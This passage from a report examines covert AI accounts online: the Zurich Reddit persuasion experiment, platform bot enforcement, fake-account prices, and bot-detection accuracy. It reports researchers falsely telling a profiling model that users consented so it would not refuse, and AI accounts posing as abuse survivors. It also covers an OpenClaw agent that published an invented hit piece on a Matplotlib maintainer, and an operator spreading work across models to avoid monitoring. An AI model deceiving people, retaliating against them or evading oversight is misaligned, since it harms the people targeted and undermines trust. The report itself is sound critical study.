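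People also resist persuasion more when they think it comes from a human. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an AI wrote all the replies but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those participants argued back more and changed their minds less. The topics were matters of opinion, like whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, so the difference might not be the same for political topics like immigration or taxes. But if it does hold there, an operator who conceals its AI gains mainly by getting into conversations that would exclude a bot, and by having each account counted as a citizen.

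*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's strong results in studies have not translated into real-world persuasion. This is a reasonable challenge to predictions of mass manipulation, but it is weaker for covert campaigns, because the most successful ones may be undetected.

For public comments, how officials respond is more relevant. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent tens of thousands of advocacy emails to more than 7,000 US state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest. Legislators replied to the AI's emails only slightly less often than to the students'. A reply doesn't show that a legislator will vote as the email asks, but GPT-3 was a much weaker writer than the models an advocacy firm can use today.

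## How well do platforms enforce their own bans on undisclosed bots?

Platforms can close fake accounts without going to court, but only if they detect them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum that bans AI-generated comments. The forum had 3.8 million users, according to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025). The researchers reported that no user raised the suspicion that an AI had written the comments.

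People on r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster gives the commenter an award called a "delta". The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) uses these existing awards to measure persuasion.

Their software selected new posts that a model could answer without knowing about recent events, and randomly chose one of three ways to reply to each. In the first, the model received only the post. In the second, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The software wrote 16 replies to each post, an AI judge picked the best in a knockout tournament, and the account posted it after a delay, usually about 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful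 content.

Some serious lies got through that review. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes an account called flippitjiBBer, which claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape. Another account wrote "as a Black man" criticising the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The accounts posted a total of 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas.

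The researchers reported much higher success rates than those totals would give, because they counted only replies to posts that were still online. Posters gave deltas to 18% of the replies tailored to them, 17% of the replies based only on the post, and 9% of the replies in the forum's style. The rate for human commenters was about 3%, so the researchers put the AI's success rates at three to six times the human rate.

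The exact ratio between the AI and human success rates means little. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but dropped the ones that later disappeared, which left 478. If annoyed or unpersuaded posters were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's rates are too high. The human rate covers everything people wrote in direct reply to a post, including careless one-liners, whereas the AI submitted the best of 16 drafts. The AI could also invent a relevant trauma whenever it helped, and nobody tested how well people would have done if they had lied too. A delta shows only that an argument impressed someone at the time. Still, the gap between 17% and 3% is large, and the AI accounts evidently passed as valued members of the forum.

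Profiling users, the most intrusive part of the experiment, made no measurable difference. The tailored replies did one percentage point better than the generic ones, well within the margin of error.

### Who paid for the Zurich experiment

The researchers argued that they could not have run the study if they had disclosed the AI. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they apologised for breaking r/changemyview's rule but thought the subject was important enough to justify it. They could also point out that the forum's users had asked strangers to argue with them.

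The moderators answered that the users had not asked to be manipulated by invented people. They had helped researchers before and were happy to provide data to those who asked first. As an example of a less intrusive method, they cited OpenAI, which had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions and had not experimented on anyone without consent. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at a Cornell University lab that studies online communities, worried that people might stop debating on the forum if they think they are talking to bots.

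404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers told the profiling AI that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data. Both claims were false, and making them is hard to defend on any view. The researchers presumably wanted to keep the model from refusing.

Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. According to the moderators, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but would not block publication, because it considered the risks minimal and the findings important. The researchers then decided not to publish. Neither the university nor the moderators named the researchers.

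The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. In their draft, the researchers said only that the committee had approved the study. The committee later said it would review such projects more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments begin.

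The moderators learned of the experiment because the researchers told them. The marketing firm behind fellside_jen would have no reason to do the same.

### Tests with bots that researchers planted

Researchers can measure enforcement more directly by putting fake accounts on a platform and seeing how many remain active. Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Bot Policies*, did this on eight platforms: X, Instagram, Facebook, Threads, TikTok, Mastodon, Reddit and LinkedIn. They registered accounts by hand, then used a script to log in through an ordinary web browser and post mostly AI-generated material.

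The script eventually posted on all eight platforms. Facebook and Instagram each suspended three accounts before a fourth survived, and each Instagram suspension also cut off the linked Threads account. The researchers checked the successful posts regularly until the end of July 2024 and found that no platform had acted against them.

The researchers concluded that all eight platforms had failed to detect and prevent their bots. The test was too mild to support this conclusion. For ethical reasons, the bots did not interact with anyone, and nearly all they posted was the word "test". The Reddit bot posted in a forum the researchers had created, and it broke no Reddit rule. The Mastodon bot did break a rule by not identifying itself as automated, but a volunteer moderator had little reason to investigate an account that had written one word. Facebook's three suspensions also show that it detected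 something, possibly the frequent logins.

The experiment shows how little a suspension hinders the operator. Registering accounts took the researchers a few hours, and after each suspension they registered a new one.

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, runs a tougher test by buying fake engagement from the companies that sell it. For the latest round, reported in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) published 126 non-political posts on seven platforms in late 2025. They paid €252 for about 38,000 likes, 28,000 views, 18,000 comments and 16,000 shares. This led them to 30,011 accounts they knew were fake, because real users had no reason to like the posts.

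The table gives the share of these accounts that each platform had removed after five weeks, the share of the purchased engagement still visible after four weeks, and the market price of a fake account.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Fake engagement remaining | Price per account (euro cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% | 71.5 |
| X | 82% | 43% | 1.3 |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% | 6.7 |
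| Bluesky | 55% | 100% | 11.6 |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% | 8.6 |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% | 0.8 |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% | 7.2 |

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give two different figures for the engagement left on TikTok, and either one would make TikTok much weaker than X.

The average removal rate rose from 13% in 2024 to 50.4% in 2025. This average gives each platform equal weight, so VKontakte, a Russian social network, counts as much as Facebook. Without VKontakte, the 2025 average would be about 43%, which is still a large improvement in one year. Sellers also took longer to deliver, supplying about 77% of an order within three days in 2025, down from about 96% in 2024.

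However, removing an account often leaves its likes in place. VKontakte deleted nearly all the fake accounts, but 70% of the engagement the centre had bought remained. Bluesky deleted more than half the accounts but none of the engagement. Someone who buys likes to make a product look popular still gets what they paid for if the likes remain after the accounts are deleted.

Reporting the accounts led to few removals. The researchers reported a sample, and no platform removed more than a quarter of it. X removed only 2.5%, though it had already deleted most of the fake accounts on its platform, so the ones left to report may have been the hardest to recognise. In an earlier round by NATO StratCom COE, more than 95% of the reported accounts were still active three weeks later.

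Platforms seem to respond better when an organisation contacts them directly about a clear case. TikTok discussed the 2025 results with the centre and removed the fake activity from the posts it was shown, but left it on the others. It also removed 78.9% of 735 accounts that Democracy Reporting International had reported for impersonating parties or candidates. Moderators can check whether an account belongs to a politician much more quickly than they can establish that a supposed hillwalker doesn't exist.

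For the same reason, the removal rates probably overstate how well platforms catch an agent like Jen. Accounts that sell likes in bulk serve many customers and leave a pattern across thousands of posts, while Jen has one customer and mostly talks about knees. Cyabra, a company that contributed to the study, found newer fake accounts that use AI-generated text to join existing conversations, but the centre did not measure how many of these accounts platforms remove.

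The centre also tested whether it could register accounts automatically. Facebook and Bluesky suspended such accounts immediately. TikTok and YouTube let the software register without solving a CAPTCHA. X and Instagram required one, but the researchers could pay another company to solve it.

### What a fake account costs

The market price of fake accounts is evidence of how well platforms enforce their bans, and it does not depend on what platforms choose to publish. Most platforms text a code to a phone number before letting someone open an account. Sellers keep racks of thousands of SIM cards to receive these codes and charge customers for each code. If a platform rejects more of the numbers, sellers use up more of them per working account and have to charge more.

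The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the daily price of account verification codes for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the index. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average worldwide price of a code was 10 US cents for X or Instagram, 11 cents for TikTok or LinkedIn, and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

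At 10 cents each, codes for the forty invented hillwalkers would cost the marketing firm $4, less than it would spend on the time needed to invent their names.

The price of a code depends on more than enforcement. The average code cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia. Platforms' enforcement presumably doesn't vary that much between countries. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and to laws that require photo identification. Comparing two platforms within one country avoids most of this problem.

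Prices also depend on demand. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, they rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. These apps reveal the country a phone number comes from, so someone trying to influence an election needs local numbers. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily pass as belonging to another. Someone who saw only the WhatsApp prices might mistake the rise for stricter enforcement.

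Because some codes fail, a working account can also cost more than the advertised price of a code. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, codes from one large seller worked 21% of the time and codes from another more than 90%. Much of the difference came from the kind of SIM. Platforms now recognise many of the cheap virtual numbers that businesses buy in bulk, while a physical SIM from an ordinary phone company looks like a normal customer's. If both sellers charged 10 cents per code, a working account would cost about 48 cents from the first and 11 cents from the second.

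The NATO centre's results also show that the price of a fake account is a poor guide to how well a platform removes fakes. X removed 82% of the fake accounts in the test, yet an X account cost only 1.3 cents. TikTok removed 4%, and an account there cost more than five times as much. Account prices mainly reflect how hard it is to open an account, and effective removal may even lower them, since buyers know the account won't last. The price of delivered engagement follows removal more closely. A standard bundle of likes, comments, views and followers cost the most on X, where the least fake engagement survived, and the least on Bluesky, where all of it survived. But views alone were very cheap on X, at €10 for about 156,000.

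Governments can also raise prices by regulating SIM cards. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, and the Cambridge team hopes to use the index to measure its effect. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers by September 2025 but kept selling numbers from other countries.

Tracing the sellers is difficult. The NATO centre made ten cryptocurrency payments to them, and Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit could reliably trace only the four that went directly to a seller's own wallet. The other six passed through payment companies that pool their customers' money.

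### Reddit's 100,000 removals a day

Reddit removes an average of 100,000 bot accounts a day, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality*. Chief executive Steve Huffman gave this figure in March 2026 when he announced new rules under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)".

Reddit now gives accounts that use automation in permitted ways an "[App]" label. It already labelled some of these programs' posts, and from March 31 it labelled their profiles too, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*. If an account behaves suspiciously, Reddit may ask for evidence that a human is behind it. Business Standard (2026) reports that the company does not want to know users' real-world identities. Huffman also promised better tools for reporting suspected bots. In July 2026 Reddit reported further results from AI filters.

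A count of removals is hard to interpret without knowing how many bots there were to remove. If operators opened 105,000 bot accounts a day and Reddit removed 100,000 of them within a minute, most users would rarely meet a bot. If operators opened 500,000 a day, the same number of removals would leave 400,000 behind. Weak enforcement can also raise the count, because an operator who comes back every morning with a new account adds another removal each day. Removing real people by mistake raises it too.

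A platform could measure enforcement better by investigating a random sample of active accounts to estimate how many are bots. It could also report how long bots last and how many people read their posts in that time. Outside researchers can supply the missing number by planting or buying fakes, as the NATO centre did, but its test did not include Reddit. The Notre Dame bot didn't break any Reddit rule, so its survival isn't evidence about enforcement. The best available test of Reddit is therefore the Zurich accounts, which kept commenting for four months.

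Advertisers want better figures because they don't want to pay to show ads to bots. Reddit earned $726 million from advertising in the last quarter of 2025. MediaPost's *AI Threatens Ad Quality, Rewrites The Internet* notes that Huffman did not estimate how many ads bots had seen. Radivojevic and colleagues suggest that platforms may hesitate to remove automated accounts because larger user numbers bring in more advertising. Reddit's new policy suggests some pressure in the other direction, since a site that sells access to human conversation loses value if advertisers doubt that its users are human.

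The labels will mostly help honest developers. The firm behind Jen would not register the account as an app, because it is useful only as long as people believe Jen is a real person who climbs hills. The account would face a human check only if it looked suspicious, and an employee of the firm could complete that check, just as a researcher in Zurich could have done for flippitjiBBer. The checks may do more against an operator with thousands of accounts, who would need thousands of people or a way to fake them.

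### Did bots close Digg?

Digg, a site where users vote on links and discuss them, had more reason than most platforms to keep bots out. It reopened as an open beta in January 2026 after years of decline and closed two months later. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, blamed an "unprecedented" influx of AI agents and automated accounts that had undermined its voting, according to Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026).

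In a letter quoted by 9to5Mac, Mezzell wrote that bots arrived "within hours" and that spammers had noticed Google still gave weight to links from Digg. The new site's old reputation made it an attractive target, because a link there could raise a web page in search results even if no human on Digg clicked it. Digg was probably also easier to manipulate than Reddit, because when few real people vote, a few dozen fake votes can put a link at the top of the page.

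It is less clear that the bots closed the site. Daily Dot treats them as the main reason, but also quotes a post from Digg's X account that mentions only a failure to find "the right product-market fit". In his letter, Mezzell also cited people's deep loyalty to the communities they already have elsewhere, in a passage quoted in disassociated's *AI spam, the latter day internet, force digg.com offline for now*. A site that can't attract enough people may fail without any bots, and blaming bots is less embarrassing for a chief executive. Without figures for fake accounts and votes, outsiders can't separate the two causes. The causes may also have reinforced each other, since newcomers had little reason to stay on a site where they couldn't trust the votes.

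Digg said the closure would be temporary, and its co-founder Kevin Rose was due to return full-time.

### The agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer

A platform or its users can recognise a bot without knowing who runs it. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. According to DeepakNess, in *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer*, the agent replied about half an hour later with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of gatekeeping. The post was about 1,100 words long and contained invented details.

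Shambaugh knew from the agent's website that it was an AI, and he closed its submission with the words "Per your website you are an OpenClaw AI agent". OpenClaw is a program that lets people run agents on their own computers. Willison (2026) also noticed a suspicious row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, a running joke among OpenClaw users, on the agent's account on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. But the agent used a human-sounding name, and a commenter on Shambaugh's blog traced its profile picture to Mary Jane Rathbun, a zoologist who specialised in crustaceans and died in 1943. Someone who saw only the GitHub account might have taken it for a person. However, the account linked to the website that identified it as an AI, so it was not an undisclosed agent in the way that Jen is.

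Matplotlib required a human to be involved in new code contributions. Shambaugh had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than he would have needed to do it himself. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he wanted to teach a newcomer, so the effort was wasted if an AI did the work. The rule worked as intended, since he recognised the agent and rejected its code. But the agent still wrote about him, and about a quarter of the online comments he saw took its side.

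Shambaugh could not find out who was responsible. The operator came forward anonymously six days after the post and described the agent as a "social experiment". According to Shambaugh, the operator said they had given the agent very short replies and little supervision, had not told it to attack him, and had not read the post before it went up. The operator had written or accepted a personality file that included the instruction "Don't stand down" and described the agent as a "scientific programming God".

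Shambaugh put the chance that the agent wrote the post without direction at 75%, the chance that the operator ordered or approved it at 20%, and the chance that a human was pretending to be an AI at 5%. His best evidence that the agent acted without direction is that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software ran the account, but weaker evidence about whose idea the attack was, because an operator can give a program a one-sentence instruction and leave it running.

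The operator also said they had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. That would make it harder for a developer to catch operators by reading their prompts, as OpenAI did with the Russians who used ChatGPT.

GitHub and the model companies may hold login or payment records that would identify the operator, but Shambaugh had no direct access to them. He wants rules that let people trace an agent to its owner, and he wants platforms to be required to enforce those rules. He found a few clues to the operator's location and background but withheld them to avoid starting a witch hunt.

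## How reliably can an undisclosed AI agent be detected?

Shambaugh knew that MJ Rathbun was an AI because the agent's website disclosed it. A moderator who suspects fellside_jen, the invented hillwalker, can examine only her posts, habits and contacts. Software can look for patterns in these, and several detectors classify more than 95% of accounts correctly in tests. But their accuracy often falls sharply on accounts unlike those they were trained on. Undisclosed agents are also presumably a small minority on most sites, so even a good detector may flag more people than agents.

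### What detectors measure

Text detectors mostly measure how predictable the words are. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "the jacket kept me", for example, "dry" is likely and "awake" is unlikely. AI writes by choosing likely words, so its text tends to be more predictable than a person's. GLTR, a tool from 2019, checks how highly a model ranks each word in a text. Fast-DetectGPT checks whether a passage is more probable than other wordings the model could have produced, and Binoculars compares the probabilities from two models. Other detectors learn from labelled examples of human and AI writing, and may pick up differences that are hard to describe.

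Detectors of machine-written text need a reasonable amount of text. *PILOT* (2025), which describes a tool for customising social media feeds, uses the detector Binoculars to mark authors whose posts look machine-written. Binoculars needs at least 64 tokens (words or parts of words), which is more than most posts contain, so the tool pools each author's recent posts and skips anyone with fewer than 280 characters.

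Behavioural detectors use an account's age, its posting hours, its number of posts a day, and whether it repeats a sequence of actions. Network detectors examine who follows and answers whom, because bots that mainly follow one another can form a dense cluster with few outside ties. Neither would obviously catch Jen, who posts a few times a week and talks to real hillwalkers.

Coordination detectors compare accounts for similarities that are unlikely to be accidental, such as identical sentences or repeated posting in the same few minutes. These similarities suggest a common operator, whether or not the accounts are automated. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for shared control on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where accounts were openly automated. Of 27,270 agents, 3,734 (13.7%) showed at least one of four signs: duplicate text, matching hours of activity, numbered versions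 of one name, or replies to their own posts. In the clearest case, 136 agents posted the same message about a crypto token 2,411 times. Replies to one's own posts are much weaker evidence, since people also write them to add an afterthought.

These detectors are hard to test because moderators rarely know which accounts are really coordinated. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) solved this by inserting AI-written campaigns into real messages from 195 Telegram channels about the conflicts involving Israel, Gaza and Iran. Software that compared the meaning of messages found the most conspicuous campaigns, even when they ran in more than one language. But it wrongly flagged channels of some political perspectives more often than others, possibly because channels that share a view describe events similarly.

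All four kinds of detector weaken against operators who adapt to them.

### How TRACE-Bot judges an account

*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, April 2026) combines text, behaviour and profile information to detect Twitter bots that use a language model.

TRACE-Bot uses Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR separately to score how likely each of an account's tweets is to be AI-written. It then summarises the account's scores by their average, their spread, the highest and lowest, and the share above a cut-off.

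Next, it turns the account's history into a string of letters, with O for an original tweet, R for a retweet and P for a reply, and compresses the string like a computer file. An account that always posts twice and then retweets produces a repetitive string that shrinks a lot, while a person's string is usually less regular and shrinks less.

TRACE-Bot also uses the account's profile, including the name, biography, creation date and number of followers. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, converts the written parts into a list of numbers. A separate neural network converts the numerical parts, the tweet scores and the compression results into a second list. A final network uses both lists to calculate the probability that the account is a bot.

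Wang and colleagues tested TRACE-Bot on two datasets. Fox8-23 contains 1,140 human accounts and 1,140 real Twitter bots that used language models. BotSim-24 comes from a simulated social network and has 1,000 human accounts and 1,906 bots. They trained TRACE-Bot on 60% of the accounts, adjusted it on 20% and tested it on the rest. The table shows the share of accounts that TRACE-Bot and three of the 11 rival detectors classified correctly, and TRACE-Bot's share when it used only one kind of information.

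| Detector | Fox8-23 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Bot | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| CACL (network) | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Arin and Kutlu (behaviour over time) | 96.3% | 81.5% |
| BotRuler (fixed rules) | 54.2% | 50.0% |
| TRACE-Bot, profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| TRACE-Bot, behaviour only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| TRACE-Bot, tweet scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

BotRuler caught almost every bot by labelling almost every account a bot, which is why its accuracy is close to 50%.

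The profile alone did as well as the whole system on Fox8-23 and better on BotSim-24, so the tweet scores, which were designed to recognise AI writing, added little or nothing. The human accounts in Fox8-23 came from older collections, mostly made between 2017 and 2019, while the bots came from a 2023 collection. The profiles may have been informative because a detector given each account's opening date could get many answers right just by separating old accounts from new ones, which would not help a moderator.

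### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 2% of a site's 1,000,000 accounts are undisclosed bots, and a detector catches 90% of the bots but wrongly flags 5% of the people. It will flag 18,000 of the 20,000 bots and 49,000 of the 980,000 people, so only about 27% of the accounts it flags will be bots.

The detector is fairly accurate, but people outnumber bots 49 to one, so its small error rate among people produces more false flags than correct ones. If it caught every bot, the share of correct flags would rise only to 29%. If instead it wrongly flagged only 0.5% of people, it would flag 4,900 of them, and about 79% of its flags would be correct.

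If *b* is the share of accounts that are bots (the base rate), *c* the share of bots the detector catches and *w* the share of people it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are correct is *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*w*). The table applies this formula to a detector that catches 90% of bots.

| Share of accounts that are bots | Correct flags if 5% of people are wrongly flagged | Correct flags if 0.5% are |
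|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 95% |
| 2% | 27% | 79% |
| 0.2% | 3% | 27% |

TRACE-Bot's results on Fox8-23 imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.8% of people. At that rate, on a site where 2% of accounts are bots, about 53% of its flags would be right. But the 1.8% comes from four people out of 228, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 0.5%, which would make 80% of the flags right, or as high as 4.4%, which would make 31% right. A test with a few hundred people is too small to show whether a platform could rely on such a detector.

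Platforms can improve these odds by running the detector on accounts that already look suspicious for another reason. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much this helps. It analyses five days of activity on a social network built for the experiment, with accounts for 225 people and 80 bots. The bots had learned to spread opinions while avoiding an automatic detector. Participants reported accounts they suspected every day.

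About 26% of all accounts were bots. Among the 30 accounts with exactly one report, the figure was 47%, and among the seven with four reports it was 86%. One report therefore raised the odds that an account was a bot by a factor of about two and a half. Where 2% of accounts are bots, an equally informative report would raise the chance that an account is a bot to only about 5%. If the detector from the first example also flagged the account, the chance would be about 48%.

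That calculation assumes that people and software make different mistakes. They seemed to in this experiment, since their judgments agreed little more often than expected by chance. The drawback is that participants never reported 228 of the 305 accounts, including 38 of the 80 bots.

### When more posts help

Judging an account by twenty posts is usually much more reliable than judging it by one. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, measured this with AUC, which for single posts is the chance that a detector rates a random AI post as more suspicious than a random human one (50% is chance). One of their detectors had an AUC of 72% on single posts from the Fox8-23 dataset. When it averaged its scores over 20 posts per account, its AUC for telling bots from people was about 97%.

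Averaging across many posts works when the errors are unrelated. If a detector wrongly flags one in five of an ordinary person's posts, more or less at random, the chance that it flags most of 20 posts is less than one in a thousand.

But suppose another member writes short, formal sentences, and the detector flags 60% of her posts. With 20 posts, there is about a 75% chance that it will flag most of them. With 100 posts, the chance rises to about 97%. Collecting more posts protects the first person but makes a false accusation against the second almost certain, because the detector keeps making the same mistake about her style. Similarly, if an agent happens to write like a typical person, the detector may keep mistaking its posts for human ones, which benefits its operator.

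A second detector doesn't necessarily fix this. Wang and colleagues used two text tools, Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR, to check each other's results, but both rely on how predictable the words are, so both may misclassify the same writer's text.

A percentage on the screen can also give a false sense of certainty. One version of the PILOT tool displayed a score from 0 to 100 beside each author's posts. The score was not the probability that an AI had written them, but a moderator could easily read "80" as an 80% chance.

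### What happens outside the training data

An early warning about false positives came from studying Botometer, which by 2020 was the most popular bot detector in social science. Researchers had used it to estimate how many bots followed politicians or shared news. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, collected its scores for 4,134 Twitter accounts every day for three months. They deliberately included easy cases, such as members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and self-declared bots.

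Rauchfleisch and Kaiser assumed that 15% of Twitter accounts were bots and used a strict cut-off from an earlier study. On that basis, Botometer would have missed about 80% of the bots, and 41% of the accounts it flagged would have been human. In the dataset with German politicians, 76% of the flagged accounts would have been human. They checked the 27 politicians Botometer had flagged and found anything like automation in only one account, whose owner had set up Facebook to copy her posts to Twitter.

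If only 2% of accounts were bots, the same error rates would mean that about one in seven accounts flagged by Botometer was a bot. In the largest set, 27% of the openly labelled bots scored above the cut-off on some days and below it on others, so their classification depended on the day. Botometer's makers fixed some of these problems in a later version.

Newer detectors also perform worse on unfamiliar data. BotBuster had classified 97% of accounts correctly in a 2017 benchmark, but when La Gatta and colleagues tested it on the bots in their experiment without further training, it got 52% right. Another detector labelled every account a bot. Trokhymovych and colleagues tested text detectors from two earlier projects, which had AUCs of 99.9% and 97% on posts from their own datasets. On single posts from Fox8-23, their AUCs were 62% and 58%.

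Even Fox8-23 is probably too easy a test. Its creators found the bots because the accounts had posted messages revealing they were AI. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that a detector that does well on such bots may struggle with more advanced ones. TRACE-Bot's 98.5% result warrants the same caution, especially because its training and test data came from the same collection.

Researchers have several ways to make detectors more dependable. Trokhymovych and colleagues had language models imitate particular Reddit and Telegram users in real discussions, which produced more than 263,000 pairs of real and imitation messages in 17 languages. Training detectors on part of this collection helped considerably, and the best one had an AUC of almost 99% when it judged whole accounts from Fox8-23, which it had not seen in training. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization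 and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) describes a detector trained on 15 collections at once, so that it would depend less on the quirks of any one. However, only one of the 15, Fox8-23, is a collection of language-model bots.

Human reports can help a detector keep up with new bots. La Gatta and colleagues retrained detectors each day on accounts that participants had reported, giving more weight to participants with better records. This often improved the detectors as much as retraining on confirmed bots did, though on some days it made them worse. After retraining, the best combination of software and human reports caught 67.5% of the bots, and 87% of the accounts it flagged were bots.

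More realistic tests would also help. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that comparing bots with randomly chosen people inflates a detector's score, and recommends using real users who post just as often. It suggests training a detector on posts about an old election and testing it on current debate, or training it on posts from X and testing it on Mastodon. A platform choosing a detector should ask for results from tests like these, with the false positive rate stated separately.

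### Can people recognise AI participants?

People seem to do somewhat better than chance when they know that an AI may be present and can concentrate on finding it. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people pairs of Reddit discussions on the same subject, one real and one AI-generated. Participants picked the real one 61% of the time, but only 56% of the time when the other was generated by Llama 3, an older open model. The most successful participants mostly said they judged by style, especially tone. Longer discussions were not significantly easier to judge.

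This was easier than spotting Jen because participants knew that exactly one discussion was fake and could compare the two, but they couldn't ask questions. In the live chats that *A Turing Test for "Localness"* (2025) describes, people recognised AI partners fairly well. But when their partner was human, they were almost evenly split between "human" and "AI". They may therefore have spotted AI partly because they were ready to suspect everyone, which would lead to many false accusations on a real forum.

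Neither Yan's participants nor the Reddit users in the Zurich experiment knew in advance to look for an AI. Yan's participants labelled AI and human teammates as AI at nearly the same rate, and none of the Reddit users voiced a suspicion.

In La Gatta's experiment, participants got no better at spotting bots over five days, during which nobody told them whether their reports were right. Native English speakers did far better than non-native speakers, averaging 0.52 compared with 0.15 on a 0-to-1 score that combines how many bots people find with how often their reports are right. The difference may reflect familiarity with the subjects as well as language, since the bots were discussing American policies. A site that relies on reports may have weaker protection in communities where many people use a second language.

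*Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) reports on middle schoolers who tried to spot AI players in a live game, and on language models given the same task. The models beat chance but did clearly worse than the children, and their performance often levelled off or declined as the conversation grew longer. Newer models might do better, but a moderator shouldn't assume that a model can recognise another model's writing just because it can produce similar text.

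### Who gets wrongly flagged

The best evidence on non-native writers comes from manuscripts that predate ChatGPT, so an AI almost certainly didn't write them. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) obtained academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers from an editing company that employs one of the co-authors, and ran them through 13 detectors with their standard settings. Binoculars flagged almost none of the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, GLTR flagged 99.9%, and a simpler tool that ranks words by probability flagged all of them.

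TRACE-Bot uses two tools, GLTR and Fast-DetectGPT. It learns how much weight to give their scores instead of simply adopting their classifications, so it would not flag as many as 99.9% of non-native Twitter users. But Wang and colleagues did not report how often it wrongly flags these users, which a platform would need to know before using it.

Binoculars' excellent result doesn't settle which tool to choose, because a detector can avoid false accusations by rarely flagging anyone. A multilingual version of Binoculars, adapted by Trokhymovych and colleagues, had an AUC of 55% on single posts from Fox8-23, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

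Everyone in Park's sample was a non-native writer, so the study can't show whether native writers would have fared better. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes an earlier experiment that compared the two groups. Seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers, but almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders. When the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the eighth-graders' vocabulary, the detectors flagged those essays more often. This suggests that a limited vocabulary was part of the problem, though the detectors may have been responding to the fact that an AI had edited the text.

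Polishing by a human editor can also make a text more or less likely to be flagged as AI-written, depending on the detector. Professional editing raised the share of Park's manuscripts that Fast-DetectGPT flagged from 25% to almost 32%, but lowered the share that MAGE flagged from 17% to 8%.

Autistic writers have also complained of false accusations. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. When they cut every post to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The differences are small, the detector is old, and using a forum is only a rough sign that someone is autistic. But on a site with millions of members, four or five extra false flags per thousand posts would affect many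 people, particularly if the same people were flagged repeatedly.

### AI-written text and AI-run accounts

A text detector can classify a post correctly and still be wrong about whether a person is behind the account. If a real hillwalker asks a chatbot to correct her English before she posts, the words may well look AI-written, but she is still a customer giving her own opinion of a jacket. Conversely, people may well have written Sendit's stock messages, so a text detector could have passed every one of them, even though software sent them.

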